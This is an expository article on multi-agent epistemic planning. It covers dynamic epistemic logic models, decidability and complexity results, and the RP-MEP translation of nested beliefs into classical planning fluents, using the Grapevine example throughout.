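# Epistemic planning with knowledge and belief: why translation into classical planning scales poorly, and the alternatives

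## What is epistemic planning, and how does it differ from ordinary planning?

Epistemic planning is a branch of automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence in which a program computes a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. In ordinary planning, the situation, actions and goal concern plain facts, such as where a parcel is. In epistemic planning, they can also concern what agents (people, robots or programs) know and believe, including what they believe about each other. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, gives the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from the post office. This is an ordinary planning problem, but it becomes epistemic if he also wants her not to find out that he has the present.

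*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) started the field and gave it its name. Classical planning, the simplest and best-developed kind, assumes a finite world that the planner can observe completely and that changes only through the planner's own, fully predictable actions. Bolander and Andersen replaced its descriptions of states and actions with those of dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), a logic of how knowledge changes. This made planning far more expressive, but with several agents no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Researchers have therefore looked for restricted versions that a computer can handle. One established method translates the epistemic problem into a classical one and gives it to an existing planner, but the translated problem grows exponentially with the depth to which beliefs about beliefs are nested.

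### Classical planning

A classical planning problem can be written as ⟨F, I, G, O⟩ (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*). F is a finite set of fluents, which are facts that actions can make true or false. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and all others count as false. I is the initial state, G is the set of fluents that must be true at the end, and O is the set of actions. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which add fluents to the state or delete them. A conditional effect, written C → l, changes the fluent l only if C holds when the action takes place. The next state is the old one, minus the fluents that the action deletes, plus those that it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that leads from I to a state containing G.

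The running example here is a small version of Grapevine, a problem Muise and colleagues use to illustrate their work. Ann, Bob and Cara each have a secret and start in Room 1 of a two-room house. Each can walk to the other room, or tell everyone in the same room any secret they believe. An agent in the other room hears nothing and assumes that nobody has said anything.

A classical version of the problem might have the fluents in1(Bob), for "Bob is in Room 1", and heard(Ann, p), for "Ann has heard Cara's secret, p", with similar fluents for the other agents and secrets. The action "Cara tells p in Room 1" has the precondition in1(Cara) and two conditional effects: in1(Ann) → heard(Ann, p) and in1(Bob) → heard(Bob, p). If Bob first walks to Room 2, that action deletes in1(Bob), so only the effect on Ann occurs when Cara speaks.

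The number of states grows quickly even in this toy problem. Each of the n agents needs one fluent for its location and n − 1 for the other agents' secrets, which makes n² fluents. Three agents give 2⁹ = 512 states, and ten give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to list.

Modern planners can still solve problems of this size because they do not need to list every state. The shortest plan is often only a few steps long. If all ten agents start in one room, for example, ten tellings are enough for everyone to learn every secret. To find such a plan while visiting only a tiny part of the state space, a planner uses a heuristic, an estimate of how far a given state is from the goal. Bolander explains that much of the field's research goes into deriving good heuristics automatically from the descriptions of the actions. One common method is to assume that actions never delete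 facts, find a rough solution to this easier problem, and use its length as the estimate. These techniques depend on states and actions being lists of plain facts, which a program can look up and compare very quickly. Anyone who can express a problem in this form can use planners that have been refined over decades.

### From facts to beliefs

Now suppose the goal is for Ann to believe p while Bob believes that she does not. The fluents above cannot express Bob's false belief, because heard(Ann, p) records a fact about Ann, not what Bob believes about it. If Cara says p while all three are in Room 1, Ann comes to believe it, but Bob sees her hear it. A plan that works is for Bob to walk to Room 2 before Cara speaks.

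Planning research had a partial remedy before 2011. In planning under partial observability, a belief state, which is the set of all states the agent considers possible, replaces the single state. In a variant of Bolander's story, the father does not know which of two post offices has the parcel. His belief state then has two members, and a plan that tries one office and then the other brings him home with the parcel in either case. But a belief state describes only one agent's uncertainty, so it cannot represent what the daughter knows or what the father thinks she knows.

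Epistemic logic supplies the missing notation. Write Bel(Ann, p) for "Ann believes p" (papers usually put a box or a letter with the agent's name as a subscript). Because Bel(Ann, p) is itself a statement that can be true or false, it can stand inside another belief. The goal above becomes

Bel(Ann, p) and Bel(Bob, ¬Bel(Ann, p)),

where ¬ means "not". A second operator, Pos(Ann, p), stands for "Ann considers p possible", and it is short for ¬Bel(Ann, ¬p).

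Five properties settle how these operators behave. Here i is any agent, and φ and ψ are any statements.

| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | If Bel(i, φ) and Bel(i, φ → ψ), then Bel(i, ψ) | Agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs |
| D | Bel(i, φ) → ¬Bel(i, ¬φ) | No agent believes both a statement and its opposite |
| 4 | Bel(i, φ) → Bel(i, Bel(i, φ)) | Agents who believe something believe that they believe it |
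| 5 | ¬Bel(i, φ) → Bel(i, ¬Bel(i, φ)) | Agents who do not believe something believe that they do not |
| T | Know(i, φ) → φ | What an agent knows is true |

Belief is usually treated as having the properties K, D, 4 and 5, a system called KD45. Knowledge has K, T, 4 and 5, a system called S5, in which D follows from T. The difference that matters for planning is T, which means that an agent can believe something false but cannot know it. These properties are idealisations. K, for example, requires agents to see every consequence of what they believe, which real people do not do.

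The depth of a formula is the largest number of belief operators nested one inside another. The fact p has depth 0, Bel(Ann, p) has depth 1, and Bel(Bob, ¬Bel(Ann, p)) has depth 2. Joining formulas with "and" does not add depth, so the whole goal above also has depth 2. Bel(Ann, Bel(Ann, p)) has depth 2 as well, but by properties 4 and 5 it is equivalent to Bel(Ann, p), and Muise and colleagues remove such repetitions first. Nesting adds new content only when the agent changes, as in "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes p".

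A group has common knowledge of p if everyone in it knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) treat as a planning task in *DEL-based epistemic planning*. Two generals must attack at the same time, but they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. One general sends word that he will attack at dawn. Even if the message arrives, he does not know that it has. The second general can send a confirmation, but then he does not know whether the confirmation arrived. Each further message that arrives adds one level of shared knowledge, but no number of messages produces common knowledge. In Grapevine, by contrast, Cara can make p common knowledge with one action, by telling it when everybody is in the room.

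### Possible-worlds models

Formulas state beliefs, and a possible-worlds model (or Kripke model, after the philosopher Saul Kripke) determines which are true. The model consists of a set of worlds, a label on each world listing the facts true there, and, for each agent, a set of arrows between worlds. One world, the actual world, represents how things really are. An arrow for Ann from world w to world v means that Ann would consider v possible if w were the actual world.

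At the start of the Grapevine example, Ann and Bob do not know whether p is true, so the model needs two worlds. The secret p is true in world u, which is the actual world, and false in world v. Ann and Bob cannot tell the worlds apart, so each of them has arrows from each world to both worlds. Cara knows her own secret, so her only arrows go from u to u and from v to v. Everyone sees who is in which room, so the location facts are the same in both worlds and can be omitted here.

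Bel(i, φ) is true at a world if φ is true at every world that agent i's arrows lead to from there. For example, Bel(Bob, ¬Bel(Ann, p)) is true at u if ¬Bel(Ann, p) is true at every world that Bob's arrows lead to from u.

1. Bob's arrows from u lead to u and v, so ¬Bel(Ann, p) must be true at both.
2. At u, Ann's arrows lead to u and v. Since p is false at v, Ann does not believe p at u.
3. At v, Ann's arrows lead to the same two worlds, so she does not believe p at v either.
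4. The inner formula is therefore true at both worlds, and the whole formula is true at u.

At this point Bob is right that Ann does not believe p, but the goal still fails because its other half, Bel(Ann, p), is false at u.

The five properties correspond to patterns in the arrows. Property T, for instance, holds when every world has an arrow to itself, so that agents never rule out the real world. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues explain why this is too strict for a planner that has to deal with mistakes. If Ann falsely believes φ, then φ is false in the actual world but true in every world she considers possible, so none of her arrows from the actual world can lead back to it. Models with property T can therefore represent ignorance but not false belief. Bolander and Andersen worked with knowledge in this strict sense. In one of their examples, they model a psychological test in which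 someone moves a marble while a girl, Sally, is out of the room. Their Sally ends up not knowing where the marble is, whereas in the usual version of the story she is confident about its location and wrong.

### Event models and the product update

DEL represents an action as a graph, as it does a state. This graph is called an event model, and its nodes are events, the different things that might be happening when someone acts. Each event has a precondition, which can be about beliefs, and a postcondition that gives its effect on plain facts. Each arrow belongs to an agent. An arrow for Bob from event e to event f means that when e happens, Bob considers it possible that f is happening.

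Suppose Bob walks to Room 2 and Cara then announces p in Room 1. The event model has two events, *tell* and *nothing*, and *tell* is the one that actually happens. The event *tell* has the precondition p, because Cara announces only what is true, and it changes no plain facts. The event *nothing* has no precondition and no effect. Ann and Cara take part, so each has an arrow from each event to itself. Both of Bob's arrows lead to *nothing*, because he doesn't hear Cara and assumes that nothing has happened.

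The product update combines a model with an event model to give the next model. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 planning competition, defines the new worlds as all pairs of an old world and an event whose precondition is true in that world. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if the agent has an arrow from the first pair's world to the second's and from the first pair's event to the second's. The event's postcondition determines which facts are true in the new world, and the pair of the actual world and the actual event becomes the new actual world.

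Of the four possible pairs in the example, (v, *tell*) is excluded because p is false at v. The other three are the worlds of the new model, and (u, *tell*) is the actual one. From there, Ann's only arrow leads back to the same world, so she now believes p. Bob's arrows lead to (u, *nothing*) and (v, *nothing*), which form a copy of the initial model in which Ann is as ignorant as before. So Bob believes, now wrongly, that Ann does not believe p. Both halves of the goal hold after two actions.

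Cara now walks to Room 2 and tells Bob as well. Ann sees her go, but the example assumes she suspects nothing. The event model is the same as before, with Ann and Bob swapped. The two worlds where p is true each combine with both *tell* and *nothing*, and the remaining world combines only with *nothing*, giving 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 worlds.

| World | What Cara did there | p | Ann believes p | Bob believes p | Ann's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
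|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | told both | true | yes | yes | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | told Ann only | true | yes | no | 2 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | told Bob only | true | no | yes | 4, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | told neither | true | no | no | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | told neither | false | no | no | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

The model has grown from 2 worlds to 3 to 5, and none of the five is redundant, because no two rows agree on all three of p, "Ann believes p" and "Bob believes p", and following the arrows from world 1 leads to all the others. Yet the situation is easy to describe. Ann and Bob both know the secret, and each thinks that the other does not. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, use almost exactly this situation as an example goal, and two private announcements achieve it.

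Extra worlds are sometimes redundant. Suppose that Cara, instead of going to Bob, tells Ann the same secret a second time. The product update again gives five worlds, but three of them satisfy the same formulas. In all three, p is true, Ann believes it, and Bob thinks that nobody has learned anything. Merging such worlds is called bisimulation contraction, and here it reduces the model to three worlds. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber show in general that repeating a private announcement changes nothing. In practice, planners that use the product update depend on contraction, because long sequences of updates otherwise produce very large models.

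How much a model grows depends on what each agent observes of an action. If Cara announces p while all three agents are in Room 1, the event model has a single event, only world u satisfies its precondition, and the epistemic model shrinks from two worlds to one. It stays at two if Bob can see Cara telling Ann whether p is true but cannot hear the answer. Bob then believes that Ann knows the answer, without knowing it himself. Burigana and Fabiano call this kind of action semi-private. The model grows to three worlds when the action is fully private, because it has to represent both what really happened and the unchanged situation Bob believes he is in.

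### Two ways to store a state

A planner can use the graph of worlds as its state and apply the product update for each action it considers. One graph holds all the agents' beliefs, at every depth. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives efficiency as the reason for this choice, since the planner only has to update one model, action by action, to predict a plan's result.

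The alternative to storing a model is to store a set of formulas. Bolander points out that the two are equivalent in classical planning, because a list of the true facts describes the world completely. With beliefs they differ, because the list of formulas never ends. For the three-world model above, it begins with p, Bel(Ann, p), ¬Bel(Bob, p) and Bel(Bob, ¬Bel(Ann, p)), and continues with beliefs nested to every greater depth. A finite list requires a maximum depth. Muise and colleagues set one, and they also exclude "and" and "or" from inside beliefs, which leaves only what they call restricted modal literals.

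That restriction rules out a belief that Ann holds at the start of the Grapevine example. She does not know whether p is true, but she believes that Cara knows, which is written Bel(Ann, Bel(Cara, p) or Bel(Cara, ¬p)). This formula is true in the initial two-world graph, although Ann believes neither alternative by itself, and a formula without "or" cannot express it. The restriction makes planning faster, however, because with the restricted formulas and all their consequences written out in advance, checking an action's precondition again only requires looking up an entry in a list.

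## How hard is epistemic planning before anyone translates it?

Whether a better translation could avoid such restrictions depends on how hard the original problem is. In that problem, states are possible-worlds models and actions are event models.

### The plan existence problem

Researchers measure the difficulty of epistemic planning with the plan existence problem, which is to determine whether a plan exists for a given initial model, finite set of actions and goal formula. The problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise.

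Classical planning is decidable because n fluents allow only 2ⁿ states, and a program can search them all. The program doesn't need to store every state, because it can guess a plan one action at a time and keep only the current state and the number of steps so far. Classical planning is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, although the time may be exponential. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber cite Tom Bylander's 1994 proof that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means that a program can convert any problem in PSPACE into a classical planning problem in polynomial time.

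An epistemic planning problem can have infinitely many states. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues' model of the coordinated attack problem starts with two worlds, and each message that arrives adds another. The worlds form a chain that contraction cannot shorten, so the number of worlds in a state grows without limit. A search that tries shorter plans before longer ones will still find a plan if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

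Bolander and Andersen proved that epistemic planning with a single agent is decidable if the agent has knowledge in the strict S5 sense. Once contraction has merged the redundant worlds, any two worlds the agent cannot tell apart differ in their facts, so a given set of facts allows only finitely many models. A second agent removes this limit, because worlds with the same facts can then differ in what the agents believe about each other. In the five-world Grapevine model, p is true in four of the worlds, and none of the four is redundant.

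### How a planning problem can simulate a computer

Bolander and Andersen proved that epistemic planning with several agents is undecidable. They showed how to turn any Turing machine into a planning problem that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of cells that each hold a symbol and a finite list of rules. The rules determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol in the current cell.

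If the tape reads 1 0 1 and the machine is at the middle cell in state q, the model has three worlds in a row, one per cell. Ann cannot tell the first world from the second, and Bob cannot tell the second from the third. The agents have to alternate because indistinguishability in S5 is transitive. If all the links were Ann's, she could not tell any of the worlds apart, and the order of the cells would be lost. The middle world has two extra facts, q and a marker that Bob's links lead to the right.

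The action for the rule "in state q, reading 0, write 1, move right and enter state r" has four events, whose preconditions hold in different worlds.

1. At the current cell, the only world where q is true, the event replaces 0 with 1 and deletes q.
2. At the right neighbour, q is false but Bob considers it possible. The event adds r there, with a marker that Ann's arrows now lead to the right.
3. At all the other worlds, the event changes nothing.
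4. If the current cell has no right neighbour, an extra event makes a second copy of its world and turns the copy into a new blank cell in state r.

The last event gives the machine as much tape as it needs. Only one rule applies at a time, so the only possible sequence of actions follows the machine's computation step by step. The goal is for some world to contain the halting state. To express this without common knowledge, Bolander and Andersen add a third agent who cannot tell any of the worlds apart, and require that this agent consider the halting state possible. An algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

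This construction uses nested belief as memory. Describing the content of the tenth cell from the first takes a formula nested nine deep. Because nesting has no limit, a model can store any amount of information even when the list of facts is short. A 2018 proof by Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, which Bolander, Charrier and colleagues reproduce in outline, needs only two agents, three actions and six facts, whereas a classical planning problem with six facts has at most 64 states. The proof keeps the actions and the goal fixed and varies only the initial model.

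Undecidability is a property of a whole class of problems, and many problems in an undecidable class are easy. In Grapevine, agents can only pass on secrets they believe, so its actions have preconditions about belief, but a short search solves the example with Ann, Bob and Cara.

### Restrictions that restore decidability

The simulation relies on actions that can make models grow, which provides the tape, and on preconditions that can mention beliefs, which lets a rule find the cell next to the current one. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues conclude that the combination of these two features makes epistemic planning so hard, and that removing either one makes it decidable.

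An action is separable if the preconditions of any two of its events contradict each other. Each world then matches at most one event, so the product update never adds worlds. Plan existence with separable actions is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. If the actions also change no facts, it is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Public announcements are separable, and so is the semi-private action in which Bob sees Cara telling Ann whether p is true. The private telling from the Grapevine example is not, because *tell* and *nothing* can both happen in a world where p is true. According to *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (2024), the useful PSPACE-complete fragments typically exclude actions that increase agents' uncertainty, so they cannot model most of the standard false-belief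 tasks.

**Plain preconditions.** Suppose instead that models can grow, but preconditions mention only plain facts and actions change only beliefs. The order of actions then makes no difference, and repeating an action eventually has no further effect. If an action has three events and the goal has depth 2, for example, using it more than 3² = 9 times achieves nothing new. A plan therefore only has to list how often to use each action. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber used this in 2015 to show that plan existence is in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. The problem was also known to be PSPACE-hard, and in 2016 Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber proved it PSPACE-complete in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning*. Their algorithm represents each world by a few counters and never writes out the whole model.

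The complexity under these conditions also depends on the shape of the event model. If it is a single event, or a chain in which each event leads only to the next, no plan needs the same action twice, and plan existence is NP-complete. If it branches like a tree, the number of leaves limits the useful repetitions, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber also found that with tree-shaped actions even checking whether a given plan works is PSPACE-hard, whereas a program can check a classical plan by carrying it out. The private telling is not a tree, since Ann's arrow from *tell* leads back to *tell*, but a program can unroll that loop into a tree that is equivalent for all goals up to a chosen depth.

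**Changes to facts.** Plan existence remains decidable if preconditions are plain but actions can also change facts, for example by moving Bob to another room. The coordinated attack problem belongs to this class, so a problem can have infinitely many states and still be decidable. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues prove decidability using histories, each consisting of an initial world and the events that have happened since. Whether an event can come next depends only on which facts are true at that point, and there are finitely many combinations of facts. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can therefore recognise the possible histories. They use it to build another automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal. For a goal of depth d, the best complexity bound that Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber report is a tower of d + 1 exponentials.

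Planning with public announcements alone is NP-complete, and planning with actions that have plain preconditions and plain effects is decidable. But Bolander, Charrier and colleagues proved that planning with both kinds of action is undecidable in general, even if the announcements have depth 1.

Another way to restrict the problem is to limit the length of the plan. If the limit is written in unary, so that 100 steps takes 100 symbols of input, the problem is PSPACE-complete for any actions. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) changes the axioms of the logic without restricting the form of the actions.

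### How much belief a precondition can mention

Charrier and colleagues also showed that planning is undecidable when preconditions can nest belief two levels deep (depth 2), even if no action changes any facts. The proof simulates a machine with two counters and stores each counter's value as the length of a chain of worlds. This left open only the case where preconditions have depth 1 and actions change no facts.

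*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the question in April 2026. The proof encodes Post's Correspondence Problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case, as a planning problem. Given a finite set of dominoes, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, Post's problem is to decide whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, gives the same string along the top and the bottom. The first actions of a plan lay dominoes by extending two branches of a model, one for each string. Later actions remove one symbol at a time from the ends of both branches. If the two symbols differ, the model keeps a permanent mark of failure. The goal is to remove both branches completely without a failure.

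Achilleos assumes at least two agents, but the result holds for both S5 knowledge and weaker forms of belief. With one agent, the problem is decidable if the agent has property 5 (when it does not believe something, it believes that it does not). Without property 5, the problem is undecidable in the logics that Achilleos considers. For several agents, the classification by depth is now complete. Without further restrictions, plan existence is decidable only if both preconditions and effects depend on plain facts alone.

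| Preconditions | Changes to facts | Event models | Plan existence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | none | single event or chain | NP-complete | Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber |
| Plain facts | none | tree | PSPACE-complete | Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber |
| Plain facts | none | any | PSPACE-complete | Charrier and colleagues |
| Plain facts | yes, depending on plain facts | any | decidable, very high bound | Bolander, Charrier and colleagues |
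| Any depth | none | separable | NP-complete | Bolander, Charrier and colleagues |
| Any depth | yes | separable | PSPACE-complete | Bolander, Charrier and colleagues |
| Depth 1 | none | any | undecidable | Achilleos |
| Depth 2 | none | any | undecidable | Charrier and colleagues |
| Depth 1 | yes | any | undecidable | Bolander and Andersen |

### Limiting how deeply agents reason

Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, keep belief in the preconditions and instead limit how deeply agents model each other. They use the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about the results of actions. Each agent has a theory of how actions work and what the other agents notice. An agent of order k attributes theories of order k − 1 to the others, down to order 0, where an agent has no theory about anyone else. This limit removes the unlimited memory that the Turing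 machine needs, because the model contains no deeper nesting.

Their method is regression, which rewrites a question about the future as a question about the present. In the Grapevine example, we could ask whether Ann will believe p after Cara privately tells her p. Ann hears the telling and knows that Cara says only what is true, so the question would become whether Ann now believes "if p, then p", which is always the case. Bob takes the telling for *nothing*, so the question of whether he will believe p would become whether he believes it already.

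Regression never produces a formula deeper than k, and with finitely many facts, only finitely many formulas of that depth differ in meaning. A search backwards from the goal can therefore discard any sequence of actions that leads to a formula it has already reached. The search must eventually stop, and if a plan exists, it returns a shortest one. The description of the initial situation can also be incomplete, because the plan must work in every model that fits it.

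The approach assumes finite sets of agents, actions and facts, and a goal no deeper than the agents' theories. It cannot express common knowledge, and its logic does not include property D, so an agent can end up with contradictory beliefs. Feng and Lakemeyer leave a planner to future work. The rewritten formulas could become very large, since the bound on their size contains the factor aᵏᵐ for a actions, order k and a plan of m steps. With ten actions, order 2 and five steps, this factor is 10¹⁰.

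### What no translation can do

These results imply that no program can translate every epistemic planning problem into a classical one that has a plan exactly when the original does. A classical problem has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search can settle whether it has a plan. Such a program would therefore make it possible to decide plan existence for epistemic planning, which Bolander and Andersen proved impossible. The argument applies even to translations that grow doubly exponentially, as long as their output is finite.

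A translation therefore has to either exclude some problems or sometimes give wrong answers, by missing plans that exist or returning plans that do not work. RP-MEP, the planner of Muise and colleagues, accepts only problems that can be expressed with its restricted modal literals and within its depth limit.

The limit does not explain why translated problems grow exponentially. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so any fragment of epistemic planning in PSPACE must have a translation of polynomial size. One such fragment allows private announcements of plain facts, as long as no action changes the facts. The general way to build such a translation is to encode the memory of a computer that solves the epistemic problem and have the classical planner simulate that computer step by step. The fluents would then describe the computer's memory instead of who believes what, so the planner's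 heuristics would probably give little guidance.

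## How does a translation turn nested beliefs into ordinary planning facts?

In RP-MEP (Restricted Perspectival Multi-agent Epistemic Planning), each fluent stands for a belief, unlike in a translation that encodes a computer's memory. "Bob believes that Ann does not believe p" becomes one fact, which a classical planner can look up, add and delete like the position of a parcel. A compiler rewrites the problem before the search begins, and any classical planner that supports conditional effects and negative preconditions can then solve it. The planner does not have to reason about beliefs, because the compiler has written all the necessary reasoning into the effects of the actions.

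### Two restrictions

Muise, Belle and colleagues, in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015), introduced the method and its two restrictions, the ban on "or" inside beliefs and the depth limit d, which the modeller chooses. A restricted modal literal consists of a fact or its negation, preceded by a chain of operators of any length up to d:

r ::= p | ¬p | Bel(i, r) | Pos(i, r)

Negation in front of an operator isn't a problem because it can always be moved inwards. For example, ¬Bel(Bob, Bel(Ann, p)) is equivalent to Pos(Bob, Pos(Ann, ¬p)). Leaving out "and" often loses no expressive power either, because Bel(Ann, p and q) is equivalent to Bel(Ann, p) together with Bel(Ann, q). It does lose expressive power after Pos, because Ann can consider p possible and q possible without considering it possible that both are true.

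Lakemeyer and Lespérance, in *Efficient Reasoning in Multiagent Epistemic Logics* (2012), cite psychological work reporting that people can handle only limited nesting when thinking about other minds. They also note that many kinds of deception depend on differences between levels of belief, some of them quite deep. Muise and colleagues write that, in their experience, most interesting uses of planning with nested belief need a nesting depth of only 1 or 2.

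Lakemeyer and Lespérance introduced the term "proper epistemic knowledge base" for a set of restricted modal literals. One of their examples is a network of programs that recommend films to their users. A program might store the literal "agent 2 believes that agent 3 considers it possible that agent 4 likes this film" and use it to decide whom to ask for a recommendation. In RP-MEP, every search state is a proper epistemic knowledge base.

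### Why each belief can be handled separately

Two statements can together imply something that neither implies alone. For example, if Ann believes p and believes "if p, then q", she believes q. A program that stores beliefs as a list would have to look for such combinations after every action. Lakemeyer and Lespérance call a set of formulas logically separable if it contains no such combinations. More exactly, whenever the set contradicts a consistent collection of "or"-free formulas, at least one member of the set contradicts that collection by itself.

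Banning "or" also bans "if ... then", which removes the puzzle about q, but this isn't quite enough. An example adapted from Lakemeyer and Lespérance has three literals:

1. Bel(Ann, Pos(Bob, p))
2. Pos(Ann, Bel(Bob, p))
3. Bel(Ann, Bel(Bob, ¬p))

The three literals together are contradictory. The second means that Ann considers a world possible in which Bob believes p. The first means that Bob also considers p possible in that world, which contradicts the third. Under property K alone, however, the third literal is compatible with either of the others on its own, because K allows an agent to consider no world possible, and such an agent believes everything, including p and ¬p. Lakemeyer and Lespérance therefore first convert a knowledge base into a normal form that makes the combined consequences explicit. This conversion can take time exponential in the depth.

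*Efficient Reasoning With Consistent Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases* (Muise, Miller and colleagues, 2015) showed that this step is unnecessary under property D, which ensures that every agent considers at least one world possible. With D, the third literal contradicts each of the first two individually. In general, a consistent knowledge base implies a literal only if one of its members alone implies it.

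Checking whether one literal implies another then only requires comparing two strings. Both must name the same agents in the same order and end in the same fact, negated in both or in neither. Wherever the second literal has Bel, the first must have Bel too, because D allows a step from Bel to Pos but not back. For example, Bel(Ann, Pos(Bob, Bel(Cara, p))) implies exactly three other literals, obtained by weakening the first operator, the last, or both. A literal's closure is the set of all literals it implies, including itself. Properties 4 and 5 add no further implications, because the compiler has already removed the repetitions that they make redundant.

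### From literals to fluents

RP-MEP plans from the viewpoint of one root agent, which can be one of the characters or an outside observer. The compiler creates one fluent for every restricted modal literal up to depth d. The fluent is true if the root agent believes the literal and false if it does not. Since p and ¬p are separate fluents, both can be false, which means the root agent has no opinion about p. The same holds for Bel(Ann, p) and its negation, Pos(Ann, ¬p).

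The rest of the basic encoding is direct.

1. The initial state contains every literal that the root agent believes at the start, together with its closure.
2. The goal is the set of fluents for the beliefs that the root agent should end up with.
3. A precondition such as "Cara believes p" becomes the requirement that the fluent Bel(Cara, p) be true.
4. An effect that gives the root agent a belief adds the fluent, and an effect that takes one away deletes it. The conditions of the effect become conditions on fluents.

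Naming a belief and treating it as a fact is still in use. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents in simulated physical environments keep track of each other's knowledge, contains a task in which agent 0 must come to know that agent 1 knows that a bowl is on a table. The benchmark's compiler creates an ordinary predicate for "agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table" and another for "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows this". It replaces the nested formula in the goal with these predicates and adds an action with which agent 1 can inform agent 0. The result is a problem in PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners.

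The planner, however, treats the fluents as unrelated names. It has no built-in rule that Bel(Ann, p) and Bel(Ann, ¬p) exclude each other, or that Bel(Ann, p) implies Pos(Ann, p). If an action only added Bel(Ann, p), the state could still contain Bel(Ann, ¬p), and the planner could use both.

### The added effects

Muise and colleagues solve this by adding conditional effects, which they call ancillary effects, to the actions. These must reproduce the definition of belief update that *Belief Update for Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases* (Miller and Muise, 2016) gives for such knowledge bases. An update first erases whatever disagrees with the new beliefs and then adds them. The compiler applies the following rules to the effects the modeller wrote, and to the effects the rules themselves produce, until no new effects appear.

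| Rule | If an action | then it must also |
|---|---|---|
| Negation removal | adds l when C holds | delete ¬l when C holds |
| Closure | adds l when C holds | add everything that l implies when C holds |
| Inverted closure | deletes l when C holds | delete everything that implies l when C holds |
| Uncertain firing | adds l when C holds | delete ¬l unless the root agent believes that C is false |
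| Mutual awareness | adds l when C holds | add Bel(i, l) for each agent i who notices the action and believes C |
| Mutual awareness | deletes l when C holds | add ¬Bel(i, l) for each agent i who notices the action and believes C |

Inverted closure matters when an action removes a belief. Suppose the root agent learns that Ann may believe p, so it has to give up the belief ¬Bel(Ann, p). If it also believes Bel(Ann, ¬p), it has to give that up too, because otherwise it could use axiom D to infer ¬Bel(Ann, p) again.

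Uncertain firing handles effects whose conditions the root agent cannot judge. Let t stand for "Cara is trustworthy". Suppose that when Cara tells Ann p, Ann comes to believe p only if she believes t. There are three cases.

- If the root agent believes that Ann believes t, the action adds Bel(Ann, p).
- If it believes that Ann does not believe t, nothing changes.
- If it has no opinion about this, Ann may or may not have been convinced. The action then deletes ¬Bel(Ann, p), and inverted closure also deletes Bel(Ann, ¬p). The root agent no longer claims to know that Ann is unconvinced, but it doesn't conclude that she believes p.

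Planners for a single agent with incomplete information had used this technique before. RP-MEP extends it to uncertainty about what other agents believe.

With mutual awareness, the modeller does not have to write out who learns what about whom. For each action and each agent, the modeller states a condition under which the agent notices the action, such as being in the same room, and the compiler derives the rest, up to depth d. The rule for deletions must not apply to an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, an action that makes the root agent unsure whether Ann believes p deletes both Bel(Ann, p) and ¬Bel(Ann, p). Without the exception, the rule would then add ¬Bel(Ann, Bel(Ann, p)) and ¬Bel(Ann, ¬Bel(Ann, p)). By properties 4 and 5, these shorten to ¬Bel(Ann, p) and Bel(Ann, p), which contradict each other.

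### One action in full

Suppose Cara tells Ann the secret p, and the modeller writes a single unconditional effect, "add Bel(Ann, p)". The depth limit is 2, the root agent is an outside observer, and Bob notices the action. The compiler turns this one effect into twelve.

| No. | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add Bel(Ann, p) | written by the modeller |
| 2 | delete Pos(Ann, ¬p) | negation removal, from 1 |
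| 3 | add Pos(Ann, p) | closure, from 1 |
| 4 | delete Bel(Ann, ¬p) | negation removal, from 3 |
| 5 | add Bel(Bob, Bel(Ann, p)) | mutual awareness, from 1 |
| 6 | add Pos(Bob, Bel(Ann, p)) | closure, from 5 |
| 7 | add Bel(Bob, Pos(Ann, p)) | closure, from 5 |
| 8 | add Pos(Bob, Pos(Ann, p)) | closure, from 5 |
| 9 | delete Pos(Bob, Pos(Ann, ¬p)) | negation removal, from 5 |
| 10 | delete Bel(Bob, Pos(Ann, ¬p)) | negation removal, from 6 |
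| 11 | delete Pos(Bob, Bel(Ann, ¬p)) | negation removal, from 7 |
| 12 | delete Bel(Bob, Bel(Ann, ¬p)) | negation removal, from 8 |

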